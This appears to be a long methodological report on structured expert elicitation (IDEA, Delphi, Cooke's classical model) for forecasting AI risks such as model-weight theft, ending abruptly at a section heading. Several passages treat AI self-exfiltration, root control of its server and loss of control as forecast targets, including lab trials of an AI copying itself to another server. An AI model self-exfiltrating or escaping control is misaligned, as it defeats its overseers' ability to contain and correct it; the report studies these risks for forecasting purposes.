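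Many elicitation studies can report only that agreement grew after discussion. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts used IDEA to score how well African plants and animals survive under different land uses. After the discussion, the standard error fell for 85% of the scores for land vertebrates and 88% of those for plants. This result is consistent with the experts interpreting the questions more uniformly, as the organisers had wanted, but equally consistent with them copying one another.

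### Whether second-round estimates are more accurate

The evidence on Delphi is moderately favourable. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi's final answers with simple averages of answers from people who had not interacted. Delphi was more accurate in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group meetings in five of eight comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists who forecast rare events.

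In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) scored both rounds of an IDEA exercise against real outcomes. In early 2016, 76 people forecast quantities for Australia's Great Barrier Reef over the following months, such as sea temperature, river discharge and the density of coral-eating starfish. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. Thirteen questions could be scored.

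| Median result | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error of individuals (0 is perfect, about 0.3 is the worst possible) | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of groups' pooled estimates | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Groups' 80% ranges that contained the truth | 69% | 77% |
| Width of groups' ranges, as a share of the full spread of answers | 20% | 20% |

The pooled estimates improved, so the experts did more than converge. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less so. The ranges also contained the true value more often without becoming wider. But averaging the first answers had already cut the error from 0.042 to 0.031, and the second round only reduced it by another 0.004. Pooling the answers from a single round would have given most of the benefit.

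The discussion was most useful for correcting large mistakes. In one question, participants estimated the average number of starfish that divers would see in a two-minute tow behind a boat. The true answer was 0.14. One participant had answered 60, realised the mistake during the discussion, and changed the answer to 0.6. If nine other group members had said 0.5, that correction would have lowered the group's mean from 6.45 to 0.51. The median would have been 0.5 both times, so organisers who pool with the median may gain less from this kind of correction.

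The benefit was much less reliable for smaller changes. Individuals who changed a best estimate came closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time, but when a group's pooled estimate changed, it improved only 52% of the time (95% interval 44% to 60%). The groups' overall accuracy could still improve because the gains tended to be larger than the losses.

Hemming and colleagues found little sign of conformity. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates, which suggests that people were too attached to their first answers. Those who had been least accurate did not change their answers more than the others, so the panel did not benefit from weaker members deferring to stronger ones.

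The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from giving people more time to think. The facilitator also reworded two ambiguous questions between the rounds, which the organisers could have done without a discussion if a pilot test had revealed the ambiguity.

About 24% of the participants withdrew, mostly because of other commitments. Their first answers were as good as anyone else's, but using those answers in the second round made the groups slightly less accurate, because the people who stayed had improved. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people for each group to allow for withdrawals. Pooling the answers of all 58 remaining participants did no better than a typical group of five to nine.

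None of this shows whether SHELF's agreed distributions are more accurate than IDEA's averages. Jiang and colleagues prefer IDEA for rare diseases because it works remotely and needs no test questions. They decline to rank the protocols by accuracy because their field lacks the data to do so. Security forecasters also lack such data for the theft of model weights.

### SaferAI's nine cyber experts

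In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, an attempt to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. The experts considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company by a criminal group of the kind that SL3 should stop.

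SaferAI gave the experts a baseline value for each part of the attack, such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at a particular step or the damage done. The baselines described a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. The experts then estimated how each value would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a certain benchmark task. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each combination of ten values and five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each set consisted of answers to the four-step question and a rationale.

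The experts worked alone in the first round. They then met online to discuss their estimates and reasons, with superforecasters as facilitators. After the discussion, they gave their final answers alone. The superforecasters were presumably comfortable with probabilities, but a good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can manage a discussion.

Murray and colleagues examined whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's mean. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened as the guesses moved further from the mean. The correlations averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08, for an expert who was almost as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing, to 0.8.

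That could reflect either overconfidence or knowledge. Someone who has spent years investigating ransomware gangs may have good reason to give a narrow range far from everyone else's. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group might be far from the truth, so the score doesn't measure calibration. The units may also affect the score. Estimates of the number of attackers can have wide ranges and lie far from the mean because the numbers are large, while probabilities can't differ by more than one. If the same correlation includes both kinds of estimate, part of it will reflect this difference in scale.

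Two answers looked more like mistakes. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI made the attackers worse off. Murray and colleagues suggest that the expert had ignored the baseline. The expert may instead have thought the baseline was far too high, in which case the rest of the panel needed to hear why. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five benchmark tasks, as if the AI's capability made no difference. A facilitator can find both patterns before the workshop by checking the first-round answers for values below the baseline and for identical estimates across tasks.

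The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Some of this reflects real uncertainty about what a very capable AI would do for criminals. But estimates of probability can't differ as widely as estimates of the number of attacks, because a probability can't exceed 100%, so the closer agreement on probabilities doesn't prove that the experts understood them any better.

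Nobody can yet tell whether the final estimates were accurate, because they describe attackers with hypothetical levels of AI help. The study also used a convenience sample of nine experts and only one scenario, which is too little evidence to establish how dangerous AI is in ransomware attacks. SaferAI still intends the approach for other dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) includes loss of control among them, where experts would have even fewer past cases to discuss.

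### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, but each rated severity only for the risks they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 experts rated the severity of each risk.

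For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no further AI-specific protections, and once assuming that they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Under the first assumption, the experts gave catastrophe an average chance of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

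| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, including hacking and self-proliferation | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Between rounds, the experts saw anonymous comments, an AI-generated summary of those comments, and charts of the panel's answers. They clearly read one another's reasons, since one objected that others underestimated how often users deliberately provoke toxic content, and another was surprised that so few people thought the arts were at risk from it. The summaries saved time, but a slanted one could have influenced the whole panel, as a biased facilitator could.

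Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so their results don't show whether feedback reduced disagreement. In later rounds, the form already contained each expert's previous answers. This saved experts from re-entering them, but it also made keeping an old answer the easiest choice. Participants in the Great Barrier Reef elicitation instead received a blank form for the second round.

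The comments showed that experts understood the questions about AI welfare in different ways, which the ratings alone would not have revealed. Some thought of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare ratings out of their main charts. In a live discussion, as in IDEA, a facilitator might have settled the meaning before the final round.

The final ratings also show why consensus must be defined carefully. For vulnerability and responsibility, the team required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to match the median exactly (the supplement gives 50%). Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference is arithmetic, because at least half the answers must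 match a median at the top of the scale, while a median in the middle can occur even if hardly anyone chose it.

The definition of catastrophe has an even larger effect on the headline result. An outcome counted if it reached the top level in any of ten areas of harm. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would over $100 billion in financial losses, power failures across several countries or a "total surveillance state". The probability of a catastrophe is therefore at least as high as the probability of crossing the easiest threshold. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths also implies a value of $100,000 per death, which is very low by the standards of safety regulation in rich countries.

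After a pilot, the team raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. If experts added up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year would still be enough to reach the new threshold. The change also left a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which began at $100 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose one or the other, and rounding up would have raised the reported chance of catastrophe.

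Forecasts that define catastrophe more strictly are far lower. In LEAP's ninth wave, where a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2030 even if AI progress was rapid. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for similarly extreme events. These figures are consistent with a 21.5% chance of an event that might cost as little as $100 billion. The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general, because some members had nominated themselves and each rated the risks closest to their own work.

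The published probabilities are means, so a minority of experts with high estimates can raise them a great deal. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

Readers also can't calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from the 18 separate estimates. Treating them as independent 10% chances would give 85%, but the same event could belong to several categories, such as a cyberattack made possible by an AI's dangerous capabilities, and the team did not ask for the combined probability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The full paper describes the numbers more cautiously, as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks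 above or below 10%.

The second scenario, with pragmatic protections, is harder to interpret. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and only five risks remained above 10%. The team kept the description of these protections short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, and accepted that experts might have imagined different policies. The lower estimate therefore shows that the panel thought protections would help, but doesn't show which ones.

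### The cost of a second round

The January 2025 poll behind *AI 2027* required one Zoom meeting. A full structured exercise takes much longer, mainly because busy people need time to answer.

| Exercise | Participants | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 security poll | About 10, eight published questions | One meeting |
| IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef | 76, then 58 | Five weeks |
| SaferAI's expert panel | 9, up to 50 sets of estimates per round | Weeks or months |
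| MIT and Queensland Delphi | 272, then 214 | Three months |

Preparation takes additional time. Jiang and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for writing and reviewing the questions, recruiting experts and testing the workshop, then two to six weeks for the elicitation. They also advise paying the experts.

A second round can take hours rather than weeks. The IDEA workshop on a US government AI project lasted three hours. In Jiang and colleagues' experience, 15 minutes of discussion is usually enough for two quantities. At that rate, the eight questions in the January poll would have needed an hour of discussion, plus time to answer them again. SaferAI's 50 sets of estimates would have needed more than six hours, so a facilitator with a questionnaire that long has to concentrate on the largest disagreements.

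Even an hour of discussion could have helped the January poll. Respondents could have established whether a "day" of hacking meant eight hours or 24. If one very high answer had produced the average of 303.4 days, the facilitator could have asked about it, as happened with the 60 starfish. Two extra hours for each of the ten respondents would have added 20 hours of expert time. The organisers could have reduced that by discussing only the two questions about root control and self-exfiltration, on which Dean's loss-of-control estimates partly depend.

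## Weighting experts by their performance on test questions

Discussion can correct a misread question or an obvious slip, but averaging the final answers still gives every expert the same influence. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more influence to experts who do well on a test. He called it the classical model because it resembles classical statistical testing. The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, whose true answers only the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers use the results to weight the experts' answers to the target questions, whose true answers nobody knows yet.

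### Scoring accuracy

For each seed and target question, experts give a low value (their 5% point), a middle value (50%) and a high value (95%). These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

Cooke's first score, statistical accuracy, compares these expected shares with the observed ones. Write *N* for the number of seeds, *s* for the observed shares and *p* for the expected ones. The gap between them is

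2*N* · *I*(*s*, *p*) = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. The gap is zero if the shares match exactly. For a well-calibrated expert and independent seeds, it approximately follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the p-value from this curve, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large through bad luck.

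Suppose an expert answers ten seeds, and the true values fall into the bins in shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The gap is

2 × 10 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89,

which gives a score of 0.83. A second expert has shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only one. The gap is then 15.0 and the score is 0.002.

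| True values in each bin, out of ten | Outside the 90% range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 4, 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

With ten seeds, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value in each outer bin. An expert with two misses, one on each side, therefore scores higher than one with a single miss. Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that if four of that two-miss expert's middle values had matched the true answers exactly, the score would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.39, because the method counts an exact match as falling in the bin below. They advise readers not to make much of differences between scores when both are above about 0.05. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so an expert who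 scored 0.83 would have about twice the influence of one who scored 0.39.

### Scoring informativeness and setting the weights

An expert could achieve a decent accuracy score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added a score for informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values, and the true one if it is known, then extends it by 10% at both ends. Someone with no knowledge would spread their probability evenly over this interval. The informativeness score measures how far the expert's answer departs from that:

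0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄),

where *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of the interval's length that lie in the expert's four bins. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Narrow ranges usually score higher, but Hanea and Nane point out that answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because the expert has put almost half the probability between 15 and 17. If the experts' answers differ by a factor of more than about 10,000, as hacking horizons easily could, the analyst measures lengths on a logarithmic scale instead.

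An expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the average informativeness score, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off. The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to one. If the first expert in the example has an average informativeness of 0.55 and the second 1.15, their weights before this division are 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 and 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.002. The second expert gives much narrower ranges but gets less than 0.5% of the total weight.

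Each expert's weight applies to their whole distribution. Suppose the target question is what percentage of simulated thefts of model weights a company's monitoring would catch. The first expert answers 30, 50 and 70, and the second answers 75, 80 and 85. With equal weights, the median of the combined distribution is about 71%, a value both experts think is unlikely. With performance weights, the median is about 50%.

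The analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the highest product of accuracy and informativeness on the seeds. Cooke proved that with a positive cut-off and many seeds, experts get their highest expected weight by stating their real beliefs. In a common variant, the analyst uses each expert's informativeness on the question at hand instead of their average, so experts lose influence on questions where they admit to knowing less.

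The cut-off often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine experts who estimated how much invasive species had cost the Great Lakes region. The 13 seeds included the weight of fish landed in 2006 and spending on sport fishing, which government agencies published after the interviews. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one or two in a billion. Two experts received all the weight, and their combined distribution scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 when all nine experts were weighted equally. The two methods gave similar middle estimates for the damage, but the ranges from equal weighting were on average a third wider.

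Even an expert with no weight can affect the result, because every expert's answers help set the interval for each question. In a study of melting ice sheets, Hanea and Nane found that removing one unweighted expert lowered the combined accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Tests against equal weighting

The evidence for performance weights comes from comparisons using seed questions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) collects the 45 studies completed by 2006 and compares performance weights, equal weights and the best single expert on the product of accuracy and informativeness. Performance weights were strictly best in 27 studies. In another 15, they tied with the best expert because the method gave that expert all the weight. The best expert was strictly best in two studies, and equal weights were best in one.

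These results overstate how well performance weights work because researchers used the same seeds to set the weights and to test them. A fairer test is cross-validation, in which researchers set the weights with some of the seeds and score the result on the rest. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) cross-validated 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. They set the weights with about 80% of the seeds and repeated the test for every possible split of that size. With ten seeds, for example, there are 45 ways to choose the eight used to set the weights.

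Performance weights did better than equal weights on the held-out seeds in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. But their advantage was much smaller than when the same seeds were used to set and test the weights. The product of accuracy and informativeness was typically 1.4 times as high as with equal weights, down from 3.4 times.

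The remaining advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. On the held-out seed questions, performance weighting was about twice as informative as equal weighting, but its accuracy score was only about three-quarters as high. Cooke's product of the two scores was therefore higher for performance weighting, which is often a real improvement. A company guarding against a rare disaster might reasonably disagree, because ranges that are too narrow could leave that disaster out.

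*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the analysis to 49 studies. Performance weights did better on held-out seed questions in 42 of them, though their average accuracy was again lower (0.43 against 0.54). The new studies included panels on political violence and geopolitics, which are closer to forecasts of theft by states than most of the engineering and health studies are.

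Cooke and colleagues also measured how close single-number forecasts came to the truth. All their percentages are relative to the same baseline, the equally weighted average of the experts' middle values. "58% closer" means that the baseline's typical error was 1.58 times as large as that of the forecasts being compared with it.

| Forecast | Closer to the truth than the baseline by | Reduction in typical error |
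|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58% | 37% |
| Performance-weighted average of the middle values | 43% | 30% |
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 29% | 22% |

When analysts combine whole distributions under both methods, equal weights produce errors about 22% larger than performance weights do (1.58 ÷ 1.29), not the 58% in the table. More than half of the total improvement comes from combining distributions instead of averaging middle values, and combining distributions with equal weights requires no seeds. The researchers also appear to have measured the errors on the same seeds that set the weights, so the benefit on new questions is probably smaller. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested performance weights on held-out seeds from 62 studies. Colson and Cooke report that the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the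 equally weighted one in 74% of about 75 million predictions. This is good evidence of a benefit, but much weaker than 75 million independent predictions would be, because the predictions reuse the same few thousand answers.

The studies also show that many experts express uncertainty poorly. The 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 included 320 experts, all established in their fields. Only 87 of them had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

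### Clemen, Bolger and Rowe

Robert Clemen raised the problem of testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them. In 2008 he removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable would happen by chance about one time in five.

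Cooke replied that removing one test question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert seems four times as credible as the second, so the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%. The tester then scores that forecast on the removed tail. Each removal shifts weight towards the expert who gave the removed answer a lower probability.

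The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it because it uses a more sensitive weighting rule and because the two experts' errors cancel perfectly, which makes equal weights ideal. Holding out 20% of the seed questions doesn't completely remove the bias. The later results are more convincing because performance weights did better than equal weights despite it.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe made a more basic objection in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because real expertise is so hard to measure reliably. If experts' scores depend mostly on luck, or on a talent for answering test questions, weighting by those scores will not improve the forecasts. In a follow-up, Bolger and Rowe called for experiments to settle the matter.

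Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts in the same panel differed only by luck. For each seed, they randomly shuffled the panel's answers among imaginary experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times per study. If only luck separated the real experts, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average accuracy score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least on seeds from the same study. The researchers estimated that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

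This answers the objection about luck but not the one about target questions, whose answers analysts seldom learn. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the answers in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the next 33. In one of those two, five property specialists forecast office rents in Dutch cities and the rents of an investment firm's own buildings. Across all 31 questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had an accuracy score of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for the equally weighted ones. But Cooke and Goossens note that the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the true rents.

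A high score also doesn't prove that an expert has useful knowledge. In another study, option traders estimated the next opening price of the Amsterdam stock index. They scored extremely well, but their forecasts were no better than a historical average. They knew how uncertain the price was and had no extra information about where it would go.

The classical model also does not adjust for overlap between experts. In a defence study that Hanea and Nane describe, three experts tied for the best accuracy score, but combining all three produced a worse score than each had alone. Removing one whose middle values were correlated with another's solved the problem. The method could similarly count the same information twice if two security specialists come from the same company.

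### Adding weights to IDEA

Organisers can combine the two approaches by having experts answer, discuss their answers and answer again, then weighting the second-round answers. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tried this in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, using the eight groups' second-round answers from the Great Barrier Reef exercise. They converted each person's answers to 90% ranges and scored them on the same 13 questions.

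| Way of combining a group's answers | Median accuracy | Median informativeness | Median combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the low, middle and high values separately | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 |
| Equally weighted distributions | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| Performance weights with the best cut-off | 0.36 | 1.56 to 1.68 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Averaging the values separately, as many IDEA studies do, made the ranges far too narrow. Combining the distributions with equal weights corrected most of this. Performance weights then made the distributions more informative without changing the median accuracy score. The study used the same 13 questions to set and test the weights, so the extra gain from 0.41 to between 0.50 and 0.60 may overstate the real improvement. In some groups, the weighted best estimate was also less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues concluded that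 weighting can improve IDEA's results but is not guaranteed to.

Averaging experts' distributions instead of their ranges therefore seems a better first step than performance weighting for a security poll with little time. It requires only some extra calculation, whereas performance weighting requires a set of good seed questions.

### Uses in cyber security

The classical model has had some use in cyber security, though apparently not for the theft of AI model weights. The collection by Cooke and Goossens includes an information security panel of 13 experts who answered 32 questions, ten of them seeds. Performance weighting gave an accuracy score of 0.71 and an informativeness score of 1.72, compared with 0.80 and 1.01 for equal weighting. The panel was thus reliable even with equal weighting, and performance weighting mainly narrowed its ranges. The best single expert had an accuracy score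 of only 0.31. Julie Ryan, Cooke and colleagues later argued for this approach in *Quantifying Information Security Risks Using Expert Judgment Elicitation* (2012), because companies lack good data on attacks.

Teodor Sommestad, Hannes Holm and Mathias Ekstedt applied the method to individual attacks in *Estimates of Success Rates of Remote Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* (2012). Security experts estimated how often an attacker could run code on someone else's machine in 24 scenarios with different defences. The weighted estimates ranged from 15% to 67% for attacks on servers and from 43% to 67% for attacks on users' computers. Questions like these suit the classical model because the answer is a success rate over many attacks. A thief who wants model weights may well need to carry out such an attack, but the estimates are too old to apply to an AI company's defences today.

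Holm and colleagues' *Indicators of Expert Judgement and Their Significance* (2014) used four cyber security surveys with 271 respondents to examine whether organisers could identify good security experts without test questions. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with calibration. Agreement with the other respondents did, with a correlation of about 0.4. However, weighting experts by agreement would strengthen any bias the panel shares.

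These findings match those from other fields. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another reflected publications and years of experience, but not accuracy. Choosing experts by reputation, as most workshop polls do, is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

### Seeds for weight theft and self-exfiltration

Good seed questions are close to the target questions in subject and form. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions about the same subject that can be checked soon after the elicitation. Their next choices are past results from the same subject that the experts haven't seen, or predictions about a neighbouring subject. Past results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. General knowledge questions don't work, because experts' scores on them don't predict how well they perform in their own field.

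For AI security, the best source may be unpublished tests by red teams, the groups that companies employ to attack their own systems.

| Possible seed | Related target | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a red team needed to reach a file of dummy weights | An attacker's success against real weights | A red team has far fewer resources than a state |
| Typical number of days before companies detected an intrusion, from a report due next month | Discovery of a theft within four weeks | The report leaves out intrusions that nobody detected |
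| Share of laboratory trials in which an AI copied itself to a second server | Success of an attempt at self-exfiltration | Laboratory defences may be much weaker |
| Best score on a new hacking benchmark in three months | Date when AI reaches a given hacking horizon | Benchmarks don't include a company's defenders |

The organisers would need companies' permission to use the first and third kinds of result, and would have to exclude from the panel anyone who had already seen those results. Hanea and Nane also recommend having one or two specialists check the seed questions. Those specialists can't then join the panel, which is a drawback when so few people understand both state hacking and frontier AI.

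A seed can also look relevant but test the wrong thing. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel on space debris whose seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that entered orbit in particular years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied erratically. Security experts who know a great deal about how attackers use software flaws could similarly do badly on a seed about how many flaws a company reported in a given month.

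Seeds should also be as independent as possible, because the accuracy score treats each one as separate evidence. If five of ten seeds are upcoming benchmark scores, a single powerful new model could push all five above an expert's ranges. The expert's accuracy score could then be no higher than about 0.0006, even if the other five answers were excellent. Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores, so such a test would give most of the weight to people who expect rapid AI progress, whatever they know about security. One or two benchmark seeds out of ten would be enough.

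### Would skill on the seeds carry over?

Skill on seed questions is most likely to carry over to target questions that require the same kind of reasoning. Someone who gives accurate ranges for how long red teams take should have an advantage in estimating how capable an AI must be to take root control of its server. The advantage should be smaller for self-exfiltration, which also depends on how a model behaves. It should be smaller still for whether China would risk valuable spies to steal a particular model, because none of the seeds in the table tests knowledge of a government's intentions.

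Experts' performance on test questions may also not carry over to questions in a different format. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities depend on each other. This is a concern for forecasts of theft, because an attacker's steps often succeed or fail together.

The terrorism panel in the collection had seven experts and ten seed questions. The expert with the best combined score had an accuracy score of only 0.02. Equal weighting gave an accuracy score of 0.06, and performance weighting gave 0.39. On held-out seed questions, performance weighting still gave a combined score about a third higher than equal weighting did. Performance weighting can therefore help on a subject that involves hostile people, but this is one small panel, and the held-out questions came from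 the same set as the others.

Organisers could test whether the weights carry over from one subject to another by dividing the seed questions by subject. They would set the weights using only the red-team questions and score the weighted forecasts on the detection-time questions, then do the reverse. If the weights did no better than equal weights on the other subject, there would be little reason to trust them on theft, which is less similar to either subject than they are to each other. One panel would have too few seed questions for a firm answer, but several panels using the same design could provide one.

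### Whether ten experts and ten seeds are enough

Ten experts is a normal panel size for the classical model. The 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 had between four and 21 experts, and Colson and Cooke found no clear relationship between a panel's size and the benefit of weighting on held-out test questions. The accuracy of the best expert mattered more. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert's accuracy score was above 0.05, and weighting can't make up for a lack of accurate experts.

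Using ten seed questions is also common, but an overconfident expert can still score well on ten by luck. Suppose eight of ten experts are overconfident, so that their 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. Each of the eight has a 15% chance of missing at most one of the ten true values. A well-calibrated expert would miss one on average. If the experts' errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the eight will miss no more than one.

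| Number of seeds | Misses expected from a well-calibrated expert | Chance that at least one of eight overconfident experts does as well or better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 2 | 25% |
| 30 | 3 | 7% |

The method often relies on one or two people, so a lucky expert can receive a large share of the weight. Small changes in the results also have large effects. Hemming and colleagues found that, with 13 test questions, one extra miss lowers the best possible accuracy score from 0.93 to 0.53.

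The weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. The researchers acknowledge that cross-validation supports the weighting method in general, not the particular weights in a study.

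Ten seeds are therefore enough to identify experts whose ranges are badly wrong, but not to choose reliably among the rest. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. An organiser with only ten could drop the experts who score below 0.05 and give the others equal weight. This would no longer be Cooke's method, and Cooke's rule for encouraging honest answers might not apply, but a single lucky result would have less influence. Organisers should choose their weighting rule before they see the scores, and publish the equally weighted result as well.

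The extra seed questions take time. Cooke and Goossens estimate that a full study takes one person one to three months, and warn that experts tire after about two hours. Adding 15 seed questions to the January 2025 poll would have increased it from eight published questions to 23, and experts would have had to give three values for each question instead of one.

### Yes-or-no events

Cooke designed a version of the classical model for yes-or-no events, but analysts rarely use it, and all 45 studies to 2006 asked about quantities. Experts sort events into groups by probability, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and the analyst checks how often the events in each group happen. With ten seeds and nine groups, most groups would contain only one event or none, so this version needs many more seeds. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing questions about events and quantities in one study.

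The hacking horizons in the January 2025 poll are quantities, so the standard method would suit them. But whether a state will steal a company's weights before 2028 is a yes-or-no question, so experts can't give 5%, 50% and 95% points for it. The organisers can turn it into a quantity by asking how many of 100 similar attacks would succeed, or how many years will pass before the first theft.

The second approach gives a probability for any date, but that probability depends on how the analyst fills in the distribution between the expert's three values. Suppose an expert's low, middle and high values for the first theft are one year, eight years and 40 years. With the usual even spread between one and eight years, the chance of a theft within two years is

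5% + 45% × (2 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 11%.

With a logarithmic scale, it is

5% + 45% × ln(2)/ln(8) = 20%.

The expert gave the same answers both times. The organisers can avoid most of this ambiguity by asking directly for the values around the date that matters to the decision.

Very small probabilities are even harder to test. The method checks whether about 5% of true values fall below an expert's low value and about 5% above the high one. An expert can pass perfectly and still misjudge the probability of a 0.1% event by a factor of a hundred, because no seed question tests estimates that far into the tails.

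## Splitting a risk into steps and using language models as estimators

Most people can't tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance, but they may be able to judge how likely each step leading to a rare event is. In decomposition, experts estimate the probability of each step and an analyst multiplies the estimates. If an attack has three steps and each succeeds one time in ten, the whole attack succeeds one time in a thousand.

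Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, say that splitting a risk into steps was first used on a large scale in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Engineers worked backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it (a fault tree), and forwards from a first fault to its possible outcomes (an event tree).

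### Multiplying the steps

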